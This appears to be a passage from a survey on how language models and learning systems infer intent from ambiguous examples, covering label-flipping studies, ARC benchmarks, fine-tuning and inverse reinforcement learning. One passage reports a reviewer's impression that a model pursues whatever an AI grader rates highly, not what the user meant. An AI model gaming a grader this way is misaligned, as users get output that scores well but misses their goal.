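*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) argues that evolution gave humans a bias towards following instructions, which plays the same role in them as instruction tuning does in a language model. The paper offers predictions but no experiments, so it is at most a reason not to assume that only machines need something like instruction tuning.

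In a more practical test, Tamkin and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 two requests to create online storage for people with Japanese names, with example commands that both placed the storage in Japan. The next request was for someone with a name like Margaret Richards. The examples fit both "always use this location" and "choose a location to match the name", and the model varied in which it followed. It chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek names. Adding one example that placed storage in Japan for someone with a name of a given origin made the model nearly perfect on other names of that origin. An employee could easily miss this ambiguity, since the location is one small part of a long command.

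Later experiments show that a model behaves very differently when all of the examples are ambiguous than when only most of them are. In one test from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, the intended task was to pick the even number from a pair. When the examples included one that ruled out picking the first number, such as choosing 4 from the pair 3 and 4, the model scored 94%. When the even number always came first, it scored 0%. The model still learned from the examples in the second case, but both rules fit them and it strongly favored "pick the first", as plenty of people would have.

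*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2 2B on turning verbs into the past tense. In some prompts, seven of the ten examples were pairs like "cut: cut", which also fit the task of copying the word. The model still got 95% right. By tracing how information moved through the network, the researchers found that information about the task from the three unambiguous examples reached the final answer and overrode the other seven. Gemma-2 2B is much smaller than Davinci, so resolving this simple kind of ambiguity doesn't require the scale that AmbiBench's results suggested was necessary in 2022.

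### One request in different words

A model that knows what a user wants should also give the same answer however the user phrases the request. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn this into a definition. A model comprehends intent if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers and prompts with different intents produce different ones. To measure how close a model comes, they divide the variation in its answers into three parts:

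$$1=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[\tilde v\mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}}+\underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p\mid I}(E[\tilde v\mid p])\big]}_{\text{phrasing}}+\underbrace{E_I\big[E_{p\mid I}(\mathrm{Var}(\tilde v\mid p))\big]}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $\tilde v$ is a numerical answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1, $I$ is the intent, and $p$ is a particular wording of that intent. The first term is how much the average answer varies with the intent. The second is how much it varies with the wording when the intent stays the same, which ideally would be zero. The third is how much the answer varies when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

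They wrote 24 estimation questions about everyday matters such as travel, money and health, and made 12 versions of each by changing details, such as the income in a tax question. To get ten wordings of each version, they had a model translate it through a chain of languages and back into English. Five models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families produced almost 1.8 million answers.

Differences in intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% in the three larger ones. Most of the variation in the small models was residual. Among the larger models, size made little difference. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters came close to a Llama model with 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording than the small ones, particularly on questions about social planning. Their answers depended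 more on the whole prompt, including the parts that shouldn't matter.

Kunievsky and Evans stress that this is a test of consistency. A model that always sorted by colour when the user meant shape would be wrong but would still meet the consistency half of the definition. The intents also differ in details that the prompt states outright, such as the income, so the model never has to infer something the user left out. The result therefore checks only one necessary condition. If the answer changes when a user rewords the same question, at least one answer reflects something other than what the user meant.

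### Puzzles that depend on human assumptions

The best-known current test of learning from a few examples is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A few pairs always fit many rules, so Chollet built the puzzles around assumptions that people share, such as that coloured cells form objects, that objects can be counted, and that a simple rule is a better guess than a complicated one. To do well, a solver needs a prior over the rules of these puzzles that resembles a person's.

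Models have improved very quickly at ARC tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited that score as evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

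But a right answer doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule, because a different rule can fit the examples and give the same answer on the test grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a collection of 480 simpler puzzles. They asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule along with the answer, then judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

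In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. That rule fits every example and gives the right answer on the test grid. However, the models received each colour as a digit, and "second smallest" makes sense only for digits. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the colour's digit and remove the first two. This rule also fits the examples, but it gives the wrong answer on the test grid.

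o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles in this setting and people solved 73%. About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure may be too low, since the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, people would be at 26%, level with o3. That seems unlikely, as many were probably just badly explained, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 7% against 27%.

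People also saw pictures, while the models read digits. Someone given the digits might well notice their order too, but nobody has tested this. It may be fairer to say that the models found a real pattern, which the format had added without the designers intending it. The effect for a user is the same. A learner's assumptions apply to the input it receives, which may differ from what the user sees.

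Beger and colleagues then checked whether a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, relied on the digits by replacing them with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. Its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 22–23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual format. If so, part of its skill came from familiarity with the puzzles rather than a general sense of which rules people find natural. The experiment was small, and the size of the effect may well be different in newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which score far higher than GPT-5.2.

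Accuracy can also understate how often a model infers the intended rule. When o3 received the grids as images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. It often inferred the rule but couldn't read or draw the grid well enough to apply it. People's wrong answers can be similarly informative, because they often come from a plausible guess about the rule, according to *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026).

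### Ten tests of the same rule

If a model is asked for its rule, people have to judge its answer, and the model may not report the rule it used. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, though, the stated rule matched the model's grid. Another approach is to test the same rule on several grids, since a shortcut that works on one will probably fail on another. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked by hand that the examples determined the rule, and corrected the 6% of puzzles that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

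The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It seems to have fully understood some rules and only partly understood others. It solved 63% of all test grids, and if its errors had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. Some of the failures are probably slips, since a single wrong cell makes a grid count as wrong. A model that knew the rule perfectly but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) goes further and tests five aspects of each rule, because producing the right grid is only one use of it.

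Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the new puzzles, which gives a rough idea of how many examples pretraining saves.

| Model | Examples per puzzle | Test grids solved | Puzzles with all ten solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, pretrained | 3 | 63% | 23% |
| VARC, from scratch | 3 | 18% | 2% |
| VARC, from scratch | 24 | 77% | 58% |

With three examples per puzzle, the pretrained model did far better than VARC. With 24, VARC overtook every pretrained model in the study, though those models still had only three. VARC would need between 3 and 24 examples per puzzle to match Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on single grids, so the larger model's advantage is worth at most about 20 extra examples per puzzle. VARC also adapted its weights to the examples from all 1,600 puzzles, which the pretrained models did not do.

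Pretraining can't explain the whole advantage either. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger pretrained model from the same company, solved only 10.5% of the test grids, fewer than VARC did with the same three examples. The study can't show how much of the improvement between the two Qwen generations came from better pretraining and how much from better training afterwards.

The researchers also examined which puzzles Qwen3.5-27B represented as similar. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a property were closer together in the network than two that didn't, where chance is 50%. The figure was 73% for the operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, 64.5% for the concept the designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside", and 58% for the way of choosing which objects to change. The choice of objects is often what is ambiguous. "Recolour the small ones" and "recolour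 the ones inside the box" involve the same operation, so a model could represent the recolouring clearly but the intended objects only vaguely. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only correlational, and they didn't test whether the model uses these representations to answer.

### When nobody states the goal

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has no example pairs. The solver enters a simple game with no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. Within months, that gap had mostly closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between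 steps. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

These scores may partly reflect practice with similar games. Claude Opus 5 set an earlier record on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. Its gain over an earlier Claude model was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. A strong prior would produce both results, since it saves a lot of exploration in familiar games but hinders the model in unfamiliar ones.

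A model can also be good at finding hidden rules without being good at working out what a user wants. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty with "what did the user want me to do". This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had introduced the model's predecessor as the most aligned in the world. But the two abilities can easily differ, because a puzzle's designer makes sure that it has one intended rule and that the examples reveal it, whereas someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a folder hasn't checked that the request makes clear what they want.

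Mowshowitz also thinks the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. In 2022, training after pretraining taught large models to use ambiguous examples well. If Mowshowitz is right, such training can also teach a model to favor what a grader rates highly over what the user wants.

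## Can a user change the model's default reading?

Users who want a model to read ambiguous examples differently from its default have to correct it. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which reading two versions of GPT-3 defaulted to, then tried to make them use the other one.

Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, with two features that predicted the label equally well. In one version, the 1s were positive film reviews and the 0s were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The model then labelled 1,200 test items on which the two features disagreed, such as a positive restaurant review. That review gets a 1 if the label depends on sentiment and a 0 if it depends on topic. The score for a feature $h$ is its *h-accuracy*:

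$$h\text{-accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of test items the model labels as } h \text{ would}}{\text{number of test items}}$$

If a model's labels match sentiment on 900 of the 1,200 items, its h-accuracy is 75% for sentiment and 25% for topic. The two figures add up to 100% because every answer matches exactly one of the features. A score near 50% means the model doesn't clearly favor either feature, though random guessing would produce the same score.

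The two models were the plain Davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table shows how often each model followed the feature that the dataset's own labels record, averaged over several rival features.

| Feature the dataset's labels record | Davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment of a review | 89% | 97% |
| whether a comment is toxic | 46% | 46% |
| whether one sentence follows from another | 32% | 66% |
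| whether the answer to a question is yes | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to features such as a review's length or its final punctuation mark. But on the film and restaurant reviews, Davinci favored sentiment only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for text-davinci-002.

On pairs of sentences, Davinci tended to rely on shallow cues. When the label could depend on either whether one sentence followed from the other or whether the two shared their words, it used the shared words about 70% of the time. The instruction-tuned model used the meaning more often than not. Si and colleagues suggest that its instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, although the two models also differed in their pretraining data. If they are right, much of the helpful default on these tasks came from training on researchers' datasets, and pretraining alone gave the expected default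 only for sentiment.

### Four ways to correct a model

Si and colleagues tried four corrections, one at a time. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words, such as "movie" and "other" for topic. They added an instruction that named the feature. They added a stock explanation to each example, giving the feature as the reason for the label. Finally, they swapped half of the 16 examples for disambiguating ones. This is how each correction changed the h-accuracy of the rival feature, in percentage points:

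| Correction | Davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting h-accuracy) | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| disambiguating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had no effect on Davinci, much as in AmbiBench. Even the best correction made text-davinci-002 follow the rival feature only about 64% of the time, and disambiguating examples did so about 52% of the time. A user who wanted the less usual task would still have got the wrong answer on a third to a half of the items where the two features led to different answers.

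The results behind these averages vary widely by feature. Eight disambiguating examples moved text-davinci-002 from 7.6% to 99.3% for topic, but only from 0.9% to 2.0% for final punctuation. By the earlier arithmetic, eight such examples multiply the odds by about 17 billion, assuming 5% label noise. An ideal learner would have switched in both cases unless it started out almost certain that punctuation was irrelevant.

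Part of the explanation may be that h-accuracy is a poor measure of a default's strength. A model that always gives the more likely label scores close to zero for the rival feature whether the odds against that feature are 50 to 1 or a billion to 1. Topic and punctuation could therefore start with similar scores despite having very different priors.

The model may also have had trouble using punctuation. When an instruction stated the punctuation rule outright, text-davinci-002 followed it on only about 15% of items. Si and colleagues suspect that some features, such as shared words, are harder for models to recognise. If a model ignores punctuation, eight labels in the corrected prompt match the sentiment and eight contradict it. The prompt then looks like sentiment analysis with random labels, which barely affected performance in the experiments Wies and colleagues cited. The model may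 have treated the contradictory examples as noise and continued to classify sentiment.

More examples of the same kind may not change the model's default reading, but a different correction might. One rival feature for yes-or-no questions was whether the question used a form of "be" or of "do". Telling the model to use this feature slightly lowered the feature's score, from 20% to 17%, but using "be" and "do" as the labels raised it to 99.9%. This was an unusually easy case, since the model could almost copy the label from the question. Still, a user who has explained a rule without success might try renaming the categories.

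### Recognising a task or learning one

The punctuation result bears on whether examples lead a model to recognise a familiar task (*task recognition*) or to learn a new pairing of inputs and labels (*task learning*), a question Brown and colleagues left open. Ordinary examples can't show which is happening, because a model would give the same answers whether it recognised sentiment analysis or learned it from the examples.

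Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models learn a new label pairing from the examples or only recognise the task. They flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They gave each model 16 examples per category and scored its answers against the true labels. A model that only recognises the task keeps its usual accuracy, while one that learns the new pairing falls well below 50%.

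The average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label in the examples was flipped. It would have fallen to 9.7% if the model had flipped every answer, so the model mostly followed the examples. The accuracy of the plain GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, and that of other small models barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they already associate with a label.

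Si's examples about punctuation had almost no effect on the same model, text-davinci-002. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the number of contrary examples, but one important difference is that flipped labels still depend on the familiar feature. The model still has to classify reviews as positive or negative, and only the names of the answers change. Giving a familiar feature a new label seems to be much easier than switching to a feature the model wasn't using.

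Wei and colleagues also used labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. In a comparison of Google's PaLM models with and without instruction tuning, the tuned 8-billion-parameter version scored 9.6 points higher with meaningless labels. But with flipped labels, no tuned PaLM model scored below chance, while the untuned ones fell as low as 31%. Instruction tuning apparently helped the models learn pairings from examples, but strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more.

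Keeping the default reading is often reasonable. Somebody who labels one glowing review "negative" has probably made a mistake. Making the same mistake 32 times in a row is much less likely, and a good reader of intentions would eventually realise that the labels are deliberate. For a user with an unusual way of sorting things, the safest label is one that describes the intended feature. A neutral label is the next safest, and a familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense is the least safe.

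### Flipped labels since 2023

Another study from 2023, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Flipped labels were also harder in later experiments, but those results conflict with the idea that only very large models can learn them.

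*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested several designs of language model, some with little more than a billion parameters. All of them learned flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text in the prompt. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples with sound reasoning but the wrong final answer, on whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. Four or five examples made little difference. As the number rose towards 40, even a model with 8 billion parameters began to swap "yes" and "no" systematically.

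In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) concludes the opposite, that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels, but the data are less clear-cut. After one flipped example, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on sentiment dropped by only 5 to 10 points. After eight, the most tested, it had dropped by more than 40 points, and about half of the answers followed the flipped labels. The prompts also began with an ordinary request to classify the sentiment, which the flipped examples contradicted, so a model that kept to the usual meaning was still following the instruction. The paper's main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

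Why might eight examples achieve so little and 40 so much? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the change as Bayesian updating in which later examples count for less than earlier ones. In simplified form, after $N$ examples,

$$P(\text{new rule})=\sigma\big(a+b\,N^{1-\alpha}\big)$$

where $a$ is the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the new rule, $b$ sets the strength of the evidence, $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose their force, and $\sigma$ converts log odds into a probability. The result is an S-shaped curve. If the prior is low, examples seem to do nothing for a long time, and then the model switches quite suddenly.

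Strong defaults are especially hard to overcome under this formula. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a default of a million to one takes four times as many examples to overcome as a default of a thousand to one. An ideal learner would need only twice as many. In the main tests, which did not involve flipped labels, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues also tried reassigning three sentiment labels, which took many more than the 128 examples that had been enough in the main tests. A user who gives up after eight examples may therefore have stopped well before the language model would switch.

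### Newer models and stubborn habits

The clearest recent case of examples overriding a default involves models that read images. Such a model often answers "2" when shown a peacock edited to have three legs and asked how many legs are visible. The question isn't ambiguous, but the model seems to recall how many legs a peacock has instead of counting. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put other animals in the prompt with the correct counts, such as a dog with five legs. This example is disambiguating because counting and recalling give different answers.

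They tested this on five tasks, which also included naming the colour of an oddly coloured animal and the shape of an altered road sign. With 16 examples, the largest model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, improved by 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted its expectations and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught it the answer format, the gain should have appeared on both kinds of picture. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern with a smaller gain, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained little.

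In the counting task, correcting the default made the largest model 6.3 points less accurate on ordinary animals. Recalling the usual number of legs works very well for an ordinary animal, and the model didn't count reliably enough to do as well without it. Examples can lead a model to use a skill without making it much better at that skill.

The choice of examples still matters for recent large language models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts containing ambiguous examples with prompts containing as many examples that identify the task. On models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, the identifying examples consistently gave higher accuracy, and their advantage generally grew as the prompts got longer.

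Current models differ greatly in how well they follow a plain instruction to do something unusual. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models for the *opposite* of a text's sentiment, counting only texts that the model had classified correctly when asked normally. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the true sentiment on 94–98% of these texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2–9% for the 27-billion-parameter model. For models between these sizes, the result could depend on the wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the same request.

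The researchers had turned off those models' reasoning mode, and reasoning seems to help with requests of this kind. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,012 instructions that go against their habits, such as giving ten pieces of advice without using a list or answering exactly half of some easy questions wrongly. OpenAI's o3 did best, at about 76%. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54%, compared with 40% for the version that answers directly.

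Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to fine-tuning on answers that annotators had written to a standard pattern, with correct facts and tidy formatting. When a user struggles to get ten tips in one paragraph, the cause is probably this fine-tuning rather than what the model learned from people's ordinary writing, which contains plenty of paragraphs. Training that makes a model's defaults suit most users can also make them harder for an individual user to change.

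### Prompting or fine-tuning

If prompting fails, the user can fine-tune the model. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers invented small languages, made of strings of symbols that follow grammar rules, so that no model could have seen them before. Both methods received the same example strings, up to 1,024. A model passed the test if it assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with errors.

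Fine-tuning generally worked better than prompting on the language in the examples, although a few models did almost as well with prompting. On languages that differed from the examples, the two methods were equally good, and both worked only if the new language was close to the old one. Prompting results also varied with the model and the language's symbols, while fine-tuning was robust to both. The effect of the symbols resembles the problem with flipped labels. Changing the symbols doesn't change the grammar, but the model may associate the new symbols with other things from pretraining, and fine-tuning seems to override those associations better.

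Prompting and fine-tuning also led models to generalise differently. The two methods produced similar rankings of strings while a model had only partly learned a language, but the rankings diverged as it got better. A user who finds a model's default by prompting it therefore can't assume that the model will have the same default after fine-tuning on a lot of data.

Defaults exist for numbers as well as categories. Someone who gives a model a few measurements and asks for a value in between relies on its assumptions about how smoothly the quantity changes. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, showed Qwen3 models up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for the next value. They then compared the models' guesses with those of ideal statistical predictors that expect smooth or rough curves. If such a predictor $k$ expects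 the value $\mu_k$ with standard deviation $s_k$, its score for the model's guess $\hat y$ is

$$\log p_k(\hat y)=-\frac{(\hat y-\mu_k)^2}{2s_k^2}-\log s_k-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

The highest-scoring predictor indicates the model's default. By this measure, all the models defaulted to rough curves, which change abruptly from point to point.

Some of this preference comes from the measure. A predictor that expects rough curves is less certain, so its $s_k$ is larger and it penalises a miss less. If a guess is 3 units from the expected value, the score is about −5.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and −2.5 with a standard deviation of 3. Akata and colleagues confirmed the problem by scoring an ideal smooth predictor, which also came out as rough. After a correction, the models sometimes appeared to favour smoother curves, though these still varied over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth functions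 moved the models' guesses clearly towards smoothness, whether the training used correct answers or rewarded small errors. Some evidence suggested that training with rewards carried over better to other functions.

Fine-tuning is less effective when the new material contradicts what a model has stored. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports tests in which the prompt gave models a premise to reason from. When the premise only added new information, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted the models' knowledge, they alternated between the stored fact and the one in the prompt, and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning improved that score only marginally.

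## Can pretrained knowledge reveal the goal behind a demonstration?

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. Someone who wants a robot arm to bring them coffee can guide the arm by hand along the path they like. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out the goal behind such behaviour. The learner looks for a *reward function* that makes sense of the demonstrated path. This function is a rule that scores situations by how much the person wants them. With the right reward function, the robot can plan a new path if someone moves the furniture, when merely copying the old movement would not help.

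A demonstration can be as ambiguous as a few labelled examples. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that is guided to carry a mug along a curved path across a table, past a laptop and a person. The demonstrator may want the mug to avoid the laptop, to come close to the person, or both, or may simply prefer curved paths.

Researchers commonly assume that people demonstrate roughly, but not perfectly, what they want. In the *maximum-entropy model*, the probability of a path $\tau$ rises with the exponential of its total reward $R(\tau)$:

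$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}}$$

The sum covers every path the arm could have taken. Learning then means finding the reward function that makes the demonstrated paths most probable.

Suppose the arm has only two possible paths, a straight one over the laptop and a curved one past the person. Suppose also that the curved path scores 2 more than the straight one whether the person wants to avoid the laptop or wants the mug close to them. Either goal then gives the curved path a probability of 88%, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. Five curved demonstrations therefore favour each goal over "no preference" by about 17 to 1, but they do not distinguish between the two goals. If the laptop is instead next to the person, so that avoiding it favours the straight path by 2, a single curved demonstration favours wanting the mug close over avoiding the laptop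 by a factor of 7.4.

Disambiguating examples of this kind helped in a recent test. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a scene with a laptop and a cup, in which only the laptop mattered. When the training data consisted of corrections to the robot's movement, every model instead learned to treat the area where the laptop and cup had started as important. When the data showed the laptop being moved away, one of the models learned roughly the right feature.

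The maximum-entropy model also assumes that people tend towards what they want. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that people tend towards what they *don't* want, every path keeps the same probability, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two explanations. A preference for simple explanations isn't enough to distinguish them either, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues. So the learner needs an assumption about how people behave as well as a prior over what they want.

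### A prior learned from other demonstrations

Before language models were good enough to help, researchers tried to learn the prior from demonstrations of related tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for starting weights $\theta$ from which a reward network could adapt quickly to any one task $\mathcal T$:

$$\phi_{\mathcal T}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L^{\text{train}}_{\mathcal T}(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_{\mathcal T}L^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal T}(\phi_{\mathcal T})$$

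The loss $L$ is low when the reward function makes the demonstrations probable, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The first formula adjusts the weights using a few demonstrations of a task. The second sets the starting weights so that the adjusted weights also give a low loss on other demonstrations of the same task.

The starting point $\theta$ acts as a prior because a few training steps can't take the network very far from it. For simple models, training for a few steps from $\theta$ is equivalent to using a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta$. Xu and colleagues call this equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

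They tested the method in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often an agent following the learned reward fetched an object and carried it to the right place.

| Starting point of the reward network | Familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| learned prior | 52% | 56% |
| random weights | 42% | 48% |
| ordinary pretraining on the same tasks | 37% | 38% |
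| learned prior, before any demonstrations | 6% | 4% |

The prior was almost useless without demonstrations, but it improved learning from five. Its advantage over random weights was small for tasks that only involved walking to a place. In a second, simpler environment, training from random weights worked as well once there were 20 demonstrations.

Ordinary pretraining, which trained one reward function to suit all the tasks on average and then fine-tuned it on the new one, did worse than no pretraining. This is probably because the average of "take the cup to the bedroom" and "take the vase to the living room" is a poor starting point for either task. The result is only weak evidence against pretraining on text, because a language model can use the earlier part of a document to infer the current task. But it shows that exposure to many tasks can fail to produce a useful prior.

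The bigger limitation is that Xu and colleagues assume new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Somebody has to choose those training tasks and collect demonstrations of them, and the resulting prior fits the tasks they chose. If none of the tasks involved drinks near electronics, there is no particular reason to expect the prior to favour "keep coffee away from the laptop".

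General human text contains plenty about coffee and laptops, so nobody has to collect that information for the robot. However, what people often write about may not be what matters in a particular kitchen. Xu and colleagues' network learned directly from images. A language model, by contrast, represents a laptop as a word, and the arm's controller may represent it only as three coordinates, so something has to connect the word to the coordinates.

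### Marking what matters

*Masked IRL* makes this connection by giving a language model a written description of what the robot's numbers mean. The robot's state has 19 components:

- three for the position of its gripper
- nine for the gripper's orientation
- three each for the positions of the person and the laptop
- one for the height of the table.

OpenAI's GPT-4o reads an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marks each component 1 if relevant and 0 if not. For this instruction, it should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop 1 and the other 13 components 0. This list of marks is the *mask*, $m$.

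The obvious way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant components to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead left them in and penalised the reward network for depending on them:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\;\sum_{j:\,m_j=0}|\Delta_j(s)|$$

Here $\Delta_j(s)$ is how much the network's reward for state $s$ changes when random noise shifts component $j$ and the instruction stays the same. The second sum covers only the components marked 0. For example, if the instruction concerns only the laptop, a shift in the person's position that changes the reward by 0.4 adds 0.4 to the penalty, while shifting the laptop adds nothing.

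The full objective is

$$J(\theta)=L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{mask}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{IRL}}$ is low when the demonstrations are probable and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example of the curved path, "avoid the laptop" and "come close to me" have the same $L_{\text{IRL}}$, so the penalty decides between them. One can read it as a prior that depends on the instruction. If the second goal's weighted penalty is higher by 3, that is like starting with odds of about 20 to 1 against it.

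Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated people who cared about up to five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature could have a positive, negative or zero weight, which gives $3^5-1=242$ preferences after excluding the one where every weight is zero. They trained the reward network on 40 preferences, briefly fine-tuned it on 30 others, and then counted how often it picked the better of two new paths.

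*Masked IRL* performed up to 15% better than a network given the same instructions without a mask, and that network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Both networks encoded the instructions with T5, a pretrained language model, so the unmasked network already had a pretrained representation of "laptop". It still picked up accidental patterns in the demonstrations. The improvement came from using a language model to work out which of the robot's measurements the word "laptop" made relevant.

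With correct masks, setting the irrelevant components to zero also beat the unmasked network. But GPT-4o's masks contained mistakes, and with those masks this method did poorly, particularly as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still gave a steady improvement. If a faulty mask deletes the laptop's position, avoiding the laptop has a prior of zero as a goal, and no number of demonstrations can teach it to the network. The penalty only gives that goal a low prior, so the network can still use the laptop's position if that explains the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty.

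### "Stay away" from what?

People also leave things out of their instructions. When a user just says "Stay away", *Masked IRL* gives a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks it to explain the difference. Someone with no special wishes would have taken roughly the shortest path, so only departures from it need a reason. If the mug passed further from the laptop than it would have on the shortest path, the user probably meant "Stay away from the laptop". If the mug avoided two objects, GPT-5 can return two instructions.

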